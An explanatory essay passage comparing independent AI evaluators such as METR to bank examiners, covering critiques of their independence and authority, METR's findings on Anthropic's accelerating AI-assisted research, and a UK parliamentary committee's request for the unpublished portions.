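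The bank comparison has critics. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it evaluates, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR had already acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it also acknowledged that needing good relations with the companies had shaped how it ran that assessment.

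Gyges is right about authority. A bank cannot ask its examiner to leave, and the agency behind the examiner can fine the bank or order it to stop what it is doing. An evaluator who finds something alarming at Anthropic or OpenAI can only tell people about it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that such evaluations may not achieve much if the findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

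AI evaluators have an advantage over bank examiners, though, because they can publish their findings, while examiners' reports on individual American banks are confidential. METR found in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speedup came from using AI to do the research. Liam Byrne, who chairs the business and technology committee of Britain's House of Commons, read the published version and asked to see the unpublished part.

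Anthropic refused on December 4. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, explained that the missing passages could help other developers speed up, and accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that a reason not to publish something is not a reason to keep it from a parliamentary committee. India's government created the same problem when it kept its central bank's 2022 report on inflation secret. Anthropic has a better reason, since publishing the details could speed up a dangerous race, but that reason applies much less to a committee that can keep them confidential.

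Evaluators would resemble bank examiners only if a law gave them a right of entry and someone other than the company funded them. Neither condition is met yet. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, while announcing that it and its new evaluator each expected to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for it. The evaluators would also need the backing of a public authority that could act on their findings. In the United States, after *Slaughter*, the president could probably dismiss that authority's leaders at will.
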